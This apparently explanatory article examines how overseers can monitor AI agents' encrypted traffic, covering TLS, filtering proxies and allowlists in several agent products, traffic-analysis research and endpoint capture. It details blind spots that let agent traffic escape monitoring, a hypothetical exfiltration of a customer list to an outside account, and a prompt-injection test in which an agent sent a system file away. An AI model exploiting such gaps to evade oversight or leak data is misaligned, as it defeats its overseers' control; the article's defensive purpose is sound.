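# Should overseers of AI agents inspect the content of encrypted traffic?

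## What an overseer can see of an agent's encrypted traffic

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a web page, and tools carry them out. Most of an agent's communication with other machines uses HTTPS, the form of web traffic encrypted with a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security). TLS keeps strangers on the network from reading passwords and bank statements, but it also prevents the overseer from reading the agent's traffic. The overseer is whoever answers for the agent's conduct, such as a company's security team or a researcher running an experiment.

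An overseer can leave the traffic encrypted and record only which hosts (named servers such as github.com) the agent contacts. It can also read the content on the agent's own machine, before it is encrypted. The most intrusive option is to decrypt the traffic on its way out, at a proxy (a server that relays connections for other machines). Decryption weakens security and privacy and breaks some software, and people who run agents disagree about when it is justified.

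### Where an agent's traffic comes from

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company laptops, defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. The model and the tools produce traffic by different routes.

The steadiest stream of traffic is the agent's calls to its model. After each action, the agent's program sends the result to the model, so a file the agent has read usually leaves the machine on this connection, even if nobody deliberately uploaded it. The connection may lead to the model's developer, a cloud platform or an aggregator that resells hundreds of models through one address. If the model runs on the machine itself, these calls produce no outside traffic. The program may also send other traffic. An older version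 of the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, listed separate hosts for the model, usage statistics and error reports.

Many agents also have built-in tools for fetching pages and searching the web. When the model provider runs the search on its own servers, the agent's machine contacts only the provider, and no local record shows which sites the search accessed.

Shell commands are less predictable. A command to install a software package may start a dozen other programs, each of which can open connections to hosts that the agent never named.

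Agents can also call outside tools through servers that use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A remote MCP server sits on the web, and the agent reaches it over HTTPS. A local one is a program that the agent starts on the same machine. Messages between the agent and a local server don't cross the network, so no network device can inspect them. The local server then opens its own connections to whatever service it works with. Canale and Soulis cite a survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

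A control that covers one of these routes can easily miss another. Claude Code's optional sandbox limits the hosts that shell commands and the programs they start can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent's web tools and local MCP servers run outside this sandbox. In Claude Science, an Anthropic research product, the app's own connections pass through the customer's proxy and TLS inspection, while the app's allowlist (a list of permitted hosts) filters most connections from the sandbox where the agent runs code. An overseer who wants to know what an agent sent therefore has several places to check.

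### What TLS hides and what it leaves in the open

Suppose an agent connects to codehost.example, an invented code-hosting site. Its machine first looks up the site's numeric address in DNS, the internet's directory of names, often without encryption. Then comes the handshake, in the form that Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, lays down as the current standard:

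1. The client (here the agent's machine) sends a message called ClientHello. It holds a random number, the protocol versions and ciphers that the client supports, and the client's half of a key exchange. It normally also names the site, because one address may serve thousands of sites.
2. The server replies with its own half. In the simplest kind of key exchange, the client keeps a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$, the server keeps $b$ and sends $g^b$, and both compute $g^{ab}$, all modulo a large prime. Someone who copies both messages cannot feasibly work out $g^{ab}$. The two ends derive their encryption keys from it and encrypt everything that follows.
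3. The server sends its certificate, which ties the site's name to a public key, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. The client checks both.
4. Each end sends a final code computed over the whole handshake, which exposes any tampering. Web requests and replies then flow as encrypted records.

An observer on the network can see only the two addresses, the site's name, the timing and the amount of data. Rescorla notes that TLS does not hide the length of the data it carries, though either end may add padding. TLS 1.3 also dropped the older key exchanges that allowed recorded traffic to be decrypted with a copy of the server's private key, so even an overseer who owns the server can no longer decrypt recordings that way. To read the content, the overseer has to become a party to the connection, or obtain it or the session's keys from one of the connection's ends.

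The size and timing of encrypted traffic can reveal a lot. Canale and Soulis report that Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of encrypted pieces of chatbot output to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%. Another method identified which agent had produced a stretch of traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 is perfect. These results are guesses from statistical models that need training for each agent and provider. They do not identify the program or the user behind a connection, and they would be poor evidence that an agent had sent a particular file.

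The site's name may not stay visible either. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies an extension that encrypts the real ClientHello inside an outer one that names only the hosting provider. An observer learns which provider the client is using but not which of its sites, unless the DNS lookup or a distinctive address reveals it. Rescorla and colleagues mention that organisations can switch the extension off by policy on machines they manage.

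#### The certificate check

Step 3 stops an impostor from posing as codehost.example. Anyone can write a certificate with that name, so the client accepts one only if a certificate authority (CA) it already trusts has vouched for it, directly or through intermediaries. The client keeps its trusted CAs in a list called a trust store. Bursztein explains in *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception* that any CA in that list can issue a certificate for any website. Whoever administers a machine can add their own CA to the list, which makes TLS interception possible. A proxy presents its own certificate for the site, reads the traffic and passes it on over a second encrypted connection.

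Programs differ in which trust store they use. According to Anthropic, Claude Code accepts both a bundled set of CAs and the operating system's store, but some installations on older versions of Node.js, the software that runs it, use only the bundled set and any CAs the user adds. Cato Networks' *Fixing TLS Inspection Issues for Claude Code*, a support page from a security vendor, warns that Claude Code and other developer tools may reject the vendor's certificate even when the operating system trusts it. The two sources may describe different versions of Claude Code. An agent that starts many programs can use several trust stores in one task, so interception may break some of its connections but not others.

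#### Proxies that do not read

A proxy can see where traffic is going without decrypting it. With an ordinary forward proxy, the client sends a CONNECT request containing the destination's host and port, such as codehost.example:443. If the proxy accepts the request, it opens the connection and will then "blindly forward data in both directions" (MDN, *CONNECT request method*). The client and the real site carry out the TLS handshake inside this tunnel. The proxy can refuse a host, log the time and count the bytes. It gets the destination from the CONNECT request, so encrypting the ClientHello does not hide it from the proxy.

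On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands reach the network only through a proxy on the same machine. The proxy compares the host in each request with an allowlist. Anthropic says the proxy does not decrypt traffic by default.

### Four kinds of visibility

Destination-level inspection means seeing or limiting which host a connection goes to, when, and with how much data, without decrypting it. It is also called "host-level" inspection. Security people sometimes use "host" for the machine being protected, but here it always means the destination and never software on the agent's machine.

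In request-level inspection, a proxy decrypts the traffic, but the overseer examines only the method, address path and headers of each request. The method is a verb such as GET (fetch) or PUT (store), the path identifies the page or file on the site, and the headers carry details such as the access token that identifies the sender. Content-level inspection also covers the message bodies in both directions, such as uploaded files, web pages and the text of replies.

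In endpoint capture, the overseer reads content on the agent's own machine, before encryption or after decryption, instead of intercepting it on the network. One source is the agent transcript, the stored record of the agent's prompts, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Another is software that monitors what programs on the machine do.

*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) shows that what an overseer can see depends heavily on the vantage point. The study ran generated MCP traffic past network intrusion sensors under several conditions. Over ordinary TLS, the sensors received only handshakes and data about the encrypted flow. When the traffic went through an intercepting proxy and the client was set to trust the proxy's CA, the sensors received readable web requests.

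### One upload, seen four ways

Take an agent whose job is to fix a bug in its company's repository on codehost.example, a site on the allowlist. At some point it runs a command that sends this request:

`PUT /repos/jdoe42/notes/contents/customers.csv`

The headers carry an access token. The body holds a short description of the change and a 45 KB customer list, which grows to about 60 KB in the text encoding the site expects. The account jdoe42 does not belong to the company.

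| Part of the upload | Destination-level | Request-level | Content-level | Endpoint capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host and port | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the command or a connection log names them |
| Time and amount of data | Yes, about 60 KB sent | Yes | Yes | Time, yes; amount only from a connection log |
| Method, account, repository and file name | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the capture covers the program that sent the request |
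| Access token | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| The customer list itself | Size only | Not examined | Yes | Yes, if the capture includes the file or the message before encryption |
| The site's reply | Size only | Not examined | Yes | As far as the program printed or logged it |
| Program and user behind the request | No | Only what the headers disclose | Only what the headers or body disclose | Yes |
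| What led the agent to do it | No | No | In part, if the proxy also decrypts calls to the model | As far as the transcript records it |

In a destination log, this upload looks like an ordinary contribution to the company's own repository because the host and port are the same and the size is unremarkable. Request-level inspection is enough to reveal the wrong account and a worrying file name, although a name like notes.txt would not have raised suspicion. If the agent had sent the same file with the version-control program git, the path would still have named the repository, but the file name would have been inside the compressed body.

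The endpoint column has the most conditions because what an overseer can see there depends on where the capture happens. If the agent typed out the whole request, the transcript contains it. If the agent ran a script with a harmless-sounding name, the transcript may contain only that name and the word "done". To see what was sent, the overseer would then need the script or a record of what it did.

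### What the overseer wants to know

An overseer can use destination records to tell whether an agent reached an unapproved place, if all of the agent's traffic passes through the point where those records are made.

The HTTP method often shows whether an agent changed something it was only supposed to read, since GET requests normally change nothing. But a remote MCP tool call travels as a POST request with the tool's arguments in the body, so a harmless lookup and a deletion can use the same method and path. This matters more as agents make more changes. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which those that change the state of the world rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

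Overseers most need to see message bodies when checking whether an agent has sent out data without authorisation (exfiltration). A large upload at an odd hour is a reason to look, but a password fits in a few dozen bytes, so an upload containing one may not stand out.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page or document in the hope that an agent will obey them. To tell whether the agent did, an overseer needs both the text that came in and the action that followed. A transcript contains the two together, but at a proxy they arrive on separate connections, perhaps minutes apart, and someone has to match them up.

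When an overseer investigates what an agent did, who could have altered a record matters as much as what the record contains. Agents commonly run with their user's privileges, so they may be able to alter logs stored on the user's machine. Canale and Soulis note that any program running as the user can write an entry in their detector's log of acknowledged warnings, so an entry does not prove that a person read the warning. A log on a separate proxy is harder for the agent to alter, though it usually shows less of the context.

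### The dispute

One side holds that an overseer needs only the traffic's destinations and the agent's own records. A short allowlist keeps data away from strangers' servers whatever the messages contain, and the transcript explains the agent's behaviour better than intercepted traffic could. The overseer also avoids the drawbacks of decryption and doesn't collect unrelated private material from the same connection. Claude Code's sandbox fits this view by default, since its proxy checks hosts and Anthropic makes the user responsible for allowing only trusted ones. Canale and Soulis likewise built their detector never to read prompts or file contents, and they think that even inferring topics from encrypted traffic comes too close to content. But they aim to find out which agents are running, which is easier than finding out what an approved agent has sent.

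Supporters of inspection reply that approving a host doesn't mean approving everyone who can receive data through it. Code-hosting sites, file-sharing services and chat platforms serve all their accounts under the same hostname, so an allowlist that lets an agent reach the company's repository also lets it reach another user's, such as jdoe42's. Anthropic acknowledges in the same documentation that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can make exfiltration possible. Code inside the sandbox may also be able to bypass a check that relies only on the hostname. Anthropic recommends that users who need stronger guarantees use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. Supporters of inspection also doubt the agent's records, which can miss what a program did after the agent started it.

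How much an overseer gains from reading the body of a request depends a good deal on the agent's job. An agent that needs only one model provider and an internal store of software packages can have an allowlist so tight that the bodies add little. A coding agent that must publish to a public site can't, so the case for reading more than the destination is much stronger. A proxy can also decrypt traffic without inspecting it. Claude Code, for example, has an experimental setting that makes its proxy decrypt traffic to replace dummy passwords with real ones, but the setting adds no content filtering.

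## Recording and limiting destinations without decrypting

An allowlist limits an agent only if the agent has no other way onto the network. Giving the agent a proxy's address doesn't achieve that, because any program the agent starts can ignore the address and connect directly. The usual procedure therefore closes the other routes first:

1. Remove the direct route. The operating system or a firewall blocks every connection out of the agent's environment except the one to the proxy.
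2. Run the proxy where the agent can't alter it, such as outside the sandbox or in a separate container.
3. Have the proxy refuse every host that isn't on the allowlist.
4. Log each decision, including the refusals.

In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, shell commands run in a network namespace, which is isolated from the machine's real network. They get the proxy's address from environment variables. According to Anthropic, curl, npm and git over HTTPS read these variables and work once the host they contact is on the allowlist, but most database drivers and plain ssh ignore the variables and fail even when the host is listed. These failures are safe, but they push users towards making exceptions.

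GitHub's agent firewall, built for automated build jobs, works whether or not programs cooperate. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes Linux kernel rules that redirect all web traffic from the agent's container to a proxy in a second container. More rules on the underlying machine drop any outgoing traffic that takes another path. If the proxy crashes, the agent's connections time out. Someone with administrator rights on the machine could delete the rules, but GitHub accepts that risk because such a person could already read the machine's secrets.

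Logging is less uniform. The network log described in Docker's *Network policies* lists allowed and refused hosts, the rule that matched, the time of the last request and a running count. That is enough to notice an odd host, but matching a connection to a step in the transcript requires a separate entry for each connection, with its time. Anthropic tells users who want to log Claude Code's sandbox traffic with their own tools to run their own proxy in place of the built-in one. Claude Code's host lists don't apply to traffic that goes through the replacement proxy, so that proxy has to do the filtering too.

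### Four sets of defaults

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the strictest default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the commands it runs have no network access until the user turns it on. The filtering proxy is a separate setting, so a user who turns on the network but forgets the proxy gives commands unrestricted access. With both on, commands can't reach any outside host until the user adds a rule allowing it.

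The version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers has a setup phase that can use the network to install software packages, and then the agent works offline by default. Installing packages first is a good way to shorten an allowlist, since package sites are often the main reason an agent needs one. OpenAI also removes any stored secrets before the agent starts.

Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, is off by default, so nothing limits where commands connect. Once the user turns it on, the allowlist is empty, and Claude Code prompts the user about each new host. Even then, if the machine lacks a component that the sandbox needs, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless an administrator has set it to stop instead. A command that fails inside the sandbox can run again outside it, usually after an approval. In the mode that skips permission prompts, commands can reach unlisted hosts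 unless someone has made the list strict. An administrator who knows about these gaps can close all of them.

A model may also approve new hosts in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent names the hosts that a command needs, and a separate classifier reviews them with the command. OpenAI offers a reviewer agent that can approve or deny blocked network requests. Overseers should check these settings before assuming that a person approved every host on the list.

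GitHub's firewall blocks any host that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, and a blocklist overrides the allowed hosts. It reads the server's name from the ClientHello and doesn't decrypt traffic by default. GitHub considered a decrypting proxy, which could have caught leaks in message bodies. It decided against one because the agent's container would have to trust a new CA, and because interception breaks certificate pinning, where a program accepts only particular certificates for a site.

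Docker, whose sandboxes are small virtual machines, asks the user to choose among three presets, described in Docker's *Local policy*. Open allows everything, Balanced blocks everything except a long list of common development sites, and Locked Down blocks everything, including the agent's own model provider. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* suggests starting with Balanced and widening it deliberately.

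| Product | Before anyone configures it | A host that isn't on the list | What the control covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No limit, because the sandbox is off | Asks the user, or refuses if the list is strict | Shell commands and the programs they start |
| Codex on the user's machine | No network access for commands | Blocked, once network access and the proxy are both on | Commands and the programs they start |
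| GitHub's agent firewall | Every host blocked until the workflow lists it | Refused | The agent's container and any containers it starts |
| Docker's sandboxes | The user must pick a preset | Refused under Balanced and Locked Down | Everything in the sandbox |

These defaults change quickly. GitHub's description dates from February 2026, OpenAI's from May and Docker's presets from August. In March, Docker's sandboxes still allowed all traffic except to private networks, and the proxy decrypted HTTPS by default but didn't inspect the content. Docker's documentation at the time used "allowlist mode" for the setting that allows everything but named exceptions, the reverse of the usual meaning.

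Moving a sandbox to the cloud can also change its policy. According to Docker's *Manage cloud network policy*, rules that a user added locally don't carry over. Docker's agent platform now blocks all traffic by default, but accounts that predate the change still allow everything. The only way to be sure which policy applies is to try connecting to a host that should be blocked.

### Traffic that never reaches the proxy

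Codex and Claude Code apply their limits to commands, so an agent's other tools can bypass the proxy. In Claude Code these include the built-in web tools and local MCP servers. Anthropic also lists hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session), the language servers that analyse code, and small helpers such as the program that draws the status line. These run with the user's full access. In Codex, the web search tool has its own setting. By default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so an overseer can leave search on while commands stay offline.

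In Claude Code, the sandbox's allowlist doesn't restrict the web-fetching tool, but a saved permission to fetch pages from a site also adds that site to the sandbox's allowlist. A user who meant only to let the agent read a site has therefore also let its commands upload to it.

Exceptions to the allowlist add to the problem. On macOS, some command-line tools, including GitHub's client gh, may fail the certificate check inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running them outside it, where they have the user's full access and stored credentials. The allowlist might then not cover the client that developers use to publish to GitHub.

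Putting the whole agent inside the boundary solves this. Anthropic recommends using a container or a virtual machine, and GitHub and Docker start from that design. The agent's calls to its model then also go through the proxy, so the model provider has to be on the allowlist.

### Approved hosts and unreliable names

Docker, like Anthropic, warns about leaks through broad hosts such as github.com. Docker tells users to allow only domains they trust with their data.

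Docker's own Balanced preset shows how hard it is to follow that advice. It allows code-hosting sites and, since version 0.35.0, every address under Azure Blob Storage, a Microsoft service on which any customer can store files. The preset keeps an agent away from unknown servers and reduces interruptions, but it is a weak defence against leaks. An overseer with sensitive data should start from the Locked Down preset and add only the destinations the task needs.

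Anthropic and Docker also warn that the hostname a program gives the proxy may not match the connection's actual destination. The proxies partly compensate by checking IP addresses as well. For example, Claude Code's proxy looks up an approved name and refuses the connection if it leads only to the user's own machine or to a cloud provider's internal configuration service. OpenAI calls Codex's version of this check "best-effort" and recommends further controls lower in the network for anyone who expects hostile DNS.

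### When the server's name is encrypted

A sensor that only monitors network traffic relies on the name in the ClientHello to identify the destination. With Encrypted Client Hello, the extension from the previous section, it can read only the hosting provider's name. The client encrypts the real name with a public key that the site's operator publishes, usually through DNS. The provider's server then decrypts the name and connects the client to the right site. The specification by Rescorla and colleagues became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the internet standards track, on 3 March 2026.

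It is unclear how much agent traffic uses the extension in late 2026. Both the client and the site must support it. Browser adoption figures would not be enough to tell, because coding agents connect largely through command-line tools and programming libraries.

Encrypting the ClientHello makes no difference to an overseer whose proxy gets the hostname from the program itself, as Claude Code's does. GitHub's design is more exposed because its firewall redirects traffic from programs that aren't set up to use the proxy and takes the name from the ClientHello. GitHub's description also mentions CONNECT requests, which would carry the real name, so the effect may vary by program. Where the firewall gets only the provider's name, it would refuse the connection unless that name was on the allowlist, and its log would show the provider instead of the site.

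An observer who doesn't have a destination's name can use its numeric address instead, but this works badly for large providers. Content-delivery networks serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses. Canale and Soulis found that when an AI service was behind such a network, their detector could identify it only for the one to five minutes that the laptop kept the DNS lookup cached.

### What size and timing reveal

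Researchers have tried to infer more than the destination from encrypted traffic. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it, so an observer can measure the length and timing of each piece. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether these measurements are enough to identify a conversation's topic.

They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. From the encrypted replies, they recorded only packet sizes and the time between packets. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations and tested them on 20 versions the classifiers had not seen. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the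 topic) with recall (the share of on-topic conversations that are flagged). The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models, while guessing would score about 50%.

Model providers treat this as a security hole. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed defences between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or had collected their data. One defence, which adds random padding to each piece, lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. The signal remains, but an overseer who used it would be relying on a leak that providers are trying to close.

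Agents have more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they use tools. When an agent generates an image, for example, there is a stretch of text, then a wait, then a large burst of data. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built AgentPrint, which, as the previous section reported, scored 0.866 at identifying agents. They wrote prompts that made each of 50 agents do its specialised task, divided the traffic into short slices of time, and trained a neural network on the number of packets and bytes in each slice. It recognised five types of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. The method would probably be less accurate with real users, who also ask their agents ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues note that such exchanges leave a much weaker fingerprint.

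The newest benchmark comes closest to addressing the overseer's question. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) aimed to help organisations audit agents without reading private content. They recorded 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, with the network traffic and the agent's logs aligned in time, and tested whether 13 existing methods could tell malicious runs from benign ones. All 13 were right more than 90% of the time, but the test set held 189 benign runs and 20 malicious ones, so a program that called every run benign would also have been right 90% of the time. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

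Four methods caught nearly all the attacks on websites, which involve a lot of unusual network activity, but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox, which look like ordinary programming from outside. Four other methods did reasonably well on all three kinds of misuse, so the traffic does carry some signal. But the test included no case like the customer-list upload to jdoe42's repository, where the agent sends a modest amount of data to an approved site, so these results give no reason to think a classifier would notice it.

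In finer-grained tests, Li and colleagues' best method identified which of five broad kinds of work an agent was doing 72.7% of the time. For individual steps, sorted into 47 groups such as searching or writing code, the best of eight methods was right 46.2% of the time. An overseer with a proxy might do somewhat better, because a proxy logs hostnames and the researchers had hidden even the numeric addresses from the classifiers.

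Accuracy also falls when the agents' setup changes. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded teams of agents working on ten categories of task. A classifier identified the right category 83% of the time when the teams in training and testing were organised in the same way. Accuracy fell to 52% when it was trained on teams that reported to a central planner and tested on teams whose members talked directly to each other, or the reverse. That is still better than the 10% expected from guessing, but a company that reorganised its agents would have to retrain its detector. All the agents in this experiment ran the same small model on the researchers' own server, which made the problem easier than it would be in practice.

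#### Why the answers are probabilistic

Encryption leaves a classifier with clues that different activities can share, so its output is an estimate of what probably happened. How far to trust an alarm depends on how rare the event is. If a share $p$ of runs is malicious, the detector catches a share $r$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of benign runs, then the share of alarms that are correct is

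$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

One of the better methods in the test by Li and colleagues caught 85% of malicious runs and wrongly flagged 1.1% of benign ones. If one run in a thousand is malicious, which is a guess and probably too high for most companies, there would be about thirteen false alarms for each malicious run caught, a precision of about 7%. A security team could accept that rate if it responded to each alarm by reading the transcript, but an alarm alone wouldn't justify disciplining anyone or shutting down a project.

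The same arithmetic weakens McDonald and Bar Or's most alarming figure. They projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic, an observer could still pick out 5% to 20% of those conversations with perfect precision for 17 of the models. At 20% recall, a single false alarm per 10,000 background conversations would cut precision to about 17%. A test with fewer than 12,000 background questions is too small to rule out an error rate that low. McDonald and Bar Or call the figure an extrapolation and advise interpreting it conservatively.

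#### Why it is intrusive anyway

Metadata can expose private information about the people who use the agents. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that research a question by browsing the web, typically visiting 70 to 140 domains. Using only the numeric addresses and times of the visits, the researchers recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by their own measure of similarity. Over several sessions, they inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. A destination log contains the same information in a more readable form, with hostnames instead of addresses. An overseer who chooses host-level records to protect privacy still needs rules on who may read them and how long to keep them.

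Zhang and colleagues also inferred users' occupations from the agents they used. Their top three guesses, out of twelve occupational groups, included the right one 73.9% of the time for simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real people, based on which agents those people said they preferred. The researchers present this as an attack on privacy, as McDonald and Bar Or do with their method. The same analysis has much the same effect on employees when their employer runs it as an audit.

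For an approved agent that keeps a transcript, this kind of inference gives a worse answer than the transcript and can still expose the user. It is more useful for finding unapproved agents, or as an independent hint that a transcript is incomplete.

### Counting which agents talk to each other

Destination records can also be useful without any guess about content. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, a project of MIT and the US Air Force, arrange them in a traffic matrix, a table with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver. Each entry is a complex number,

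$$A(i,j) = v + u\sqrt{-1},$$

where $v$ counts the messages that agent $i$ delivered to agent $j$ and $u$ counts those that failed. The complex number is a compact way to store two counts in one cell. The researchers keep the failures because agents often time out or abandon what they are doing. A second matrix records every intermediate hop, so it differs from the first when agents relay messages for each other.

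They tested the idea on simulated agents exploring a grid. In the simplest arrangement, one orchestrator gives orders to several subagents, which report only to it. All the traffic sits in the first row and first column of the matrix, and a number anywhere else means that two subagents have communicated directly. In another arrangement, two of the subagents had subordinates of their own. The matrix showed that chain of command too, and an overseer could spot a break in it without reading the messages.

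This is a demonstration and not yet a detector, since Tsoukatos and colleagues report no tests with misbehaving agents and no error rates. In the baseline, the simulated agents' orchestrator followed a simple rule and used no language model. Real agents may also change their communication patterns for good reasons, in which case an unexpected entry would often be harmless.

The bookkeeping would be easy to adopt because a proxy's log already contains most of the necessary data. Each row would represent an agent and each column an outside host, with $v$ counting the connections the proxy allowed and $u$ the ones it refused. In Docker's sample log, 15 allowed requests to Anthropic's servers would become $15 + 0\sqrt{-1}$, and three refused requests to an internal company server would become $0 + 3\sqrt{-1}$. The second entry is worth investigating because an agent that keeps trying a forbidden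 host is either badly configured or doing something it shouldn't. The upload to jdoe42's repository, by contrast, would add one more allowed connection to codehost.example, a host the agent already uses for its work.

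## Reading content on the agent's own machine

An agent's program records nearly everything the agent thinks and types. People keep no such record, so an employer who monitors staff has to work from traces. An agent's overseer often also runs the machine the agent works on, and may already have most of the content that decrypting its traffic would provide.

### What transcripts contain and what they miss

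The agent's program assembles each message to the model as readable text before TLS encrypts it. Saving a copy at that point is easy, and the saved copies make up the transcript. The transcript may lack the model's full reasoning, because companies that sell access to models often release only a summary of it. A tool log is narrower. For a shell command, it typically records the command, the time, the printed output and a code that indicates success or failure.

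An overseer with a complete transcript gains little by decrypting the agent's calls to its model, because those calls mostly contain the same text. The case for interception therefore depends on the agent's other traffic.

The transcript contains much less information about programs the agent starts, since it records only the command and whatever the program prints. Similarly, for MCP servers, it records the agent's request and the server's answer, but not the server's own exchanges with other services.

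How much this matters depends on where the program came from. When coding agents write their own scripts, as they often do, the transcript includes the code, and a reviewer can work out what the script would have sent. If the script came with a downloaded package, the reviewer may have only its name. The transcript would be little help, for example, if a package's installer had sent the customer list to jdoe42's repository.

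### Capturing content at the encryption library

An overseer can fill part of this gap by recording what programs do as they run. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and run them whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and will not access memory it shouldn't. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used eBPF to read an agent's encrypted conversations with its model without a proxy.

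Their method relies on the fact that most programs don't do their own encryption. They hand readable text to a shared library such as OpenSSL, whose function SSL_write encrypts outgoing data. Another function, SSL_read, returns incoming data after decryption. AgentSight works as follows:

1. It attaches eBPF programs to these two functions. Each time a program calls one of them, AgentSight copies the readable text. The TLS connection itself doesn't change.
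2. It joins the text back together, because models send their replies in many small pieces.
3. It attaches further eBPF programs to the kernel, which record when a program starts, opens a file or opens a network connection.
4. It builds a family tree of programs. Every program has a parent, so AgentSight can trace a command back to the agent through any number of intermediate programs. It discards events from unrelated programs inside the kernel, which keeps the volume manageable.
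5. It links the model's replies to later actions. An action counts as related if it follows a reply within a short window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if it uses a file name, web address or command that appeared in the reply.
6. It gives the combined record to a second language model, which judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

The hook in step 1 runs when a particular process calls the library, so the kernel can supply the process ID along with the text. A proxy on another machine receives only the connection and has to infer which program opened it. The links in step 5 are less certain because the window can miss delayed actions and include unrelated ones.

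Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with it and three times without. Examining a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling a repository 0.4% longer, for an average of 2.9%. The differences range from a third of a second to about four seconds, and a model's response time can vary by that much from run to run, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the overhead is clearly small. The measurements cover only time, and an overseer would also have to account for the price of the second model.

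The researchers also tested a prompt injection by asking an agent to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent sent a system file to an outside server as if this were part of the build. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. An ordinary tool log might have shown only a successful build step. But this was one attack, and the researchers report no false-alarm rate on ordinary work, which a company would need to know before relying on the second model.

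#### Programs it cannot read

The hooks capture text only from programs that call the hooked functions. Zheng and colleagues don't list the programs that the hooks miss, but the design implies some. Programs written in Go normally use Go's own TLS code, so hooks on OpenSSL would capture nothing from a Go program such as GitHub's client, gh. Other programs include their own copy of an encryption library, and the overseer has to find the functions to hook in each copy.

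Even then, the kernel still records which program ran, which files it opened and which address it contacted. If the agent started a program that opened customers.csv and then connected to codehost.example, an investigator would have good reason to suspect a leak without seeing the message. But the record wouldn't show which account received the message, so the investigator couldn't tell whether it went to jdoe42's repository or the company's own.

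Virtual machines are a bigger obstacle. Each has its own kernel, so a sensor on the host machine can't monitor the programs inside. An overseer who uses virtual-machine sandboxes, such as Docker's, has to put the sensor in the virtual machine with the agent.

Where capture at the library works, the client still checks the real server's certificate, so nobody has to add a CA to its trust store, as they would for a decrypting proxy. But the sensor needs administrator rights, and it can collect passwords and access tokens in readable form. Whoever stores the output has to protect it at least as well as the agent's own credentials.

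### Finding agents that nobody approved

Transcripts and sensors aimed at a particular agent are useful only if the overseer knows the agent exists. Employers often don't, so Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows laptops that runs once an hour. It examines running programs, open connections, recent DNS lookups, installed software, configuration files and the operating system's records of past activity. Its main rule for home-made agents looks for a program that is connected to a known AI service and has also started a command shell. If the detector finds an unapproved agent, it notifies the user but doesn't block anything.

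The researchers tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that weren't agents by themselves, and 9 harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", copies of the agents' scripts that connected to an ordinary web service instead of an AI service. They ran everything five times as a standard user and five times as an administrator, and compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors, one based on known program names and two based only on behaviour.

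The name-based detector found none of the agents, because all 12 were home-made. The behavioural rules found 9 and 10 of them, but each also flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads, including all three twins. Agent Detector found all 12 agents in most of the standard-user runs and 11 in the administrator runs, with no false alarms in either. Each of its scans took about 154 milliseconds.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that these figures overstate their program's performance. They had corrected two of its rules after earlier versions failed on the same test cases. The program detected two of the 12 agents in only three of the five standard-user runs. They also ran every scan seconds after the agent started, when the evidence was fresh. In a separate trial, they scanned an intermittently connected agent at 40 random moments and found it 15 times. The program also missed an agent that ran for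 only five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted service. With 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the share it finds runs from 74% to 100%, and this range doesn't account for the favourable test conditions.

The study also compares the places from which an organisation could look for agents. The table gives part of that comparison, which the researchers based on how each method works rather than on measured performance.

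| Method | Finds home-made agents | Finds models running on the laptop | Works away from the company network | Identifies the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company proxy or catalogue of cloud services | In part | No | In part | In part |
| Statistical analysis of encrypted traffic | In part | No | No | No |
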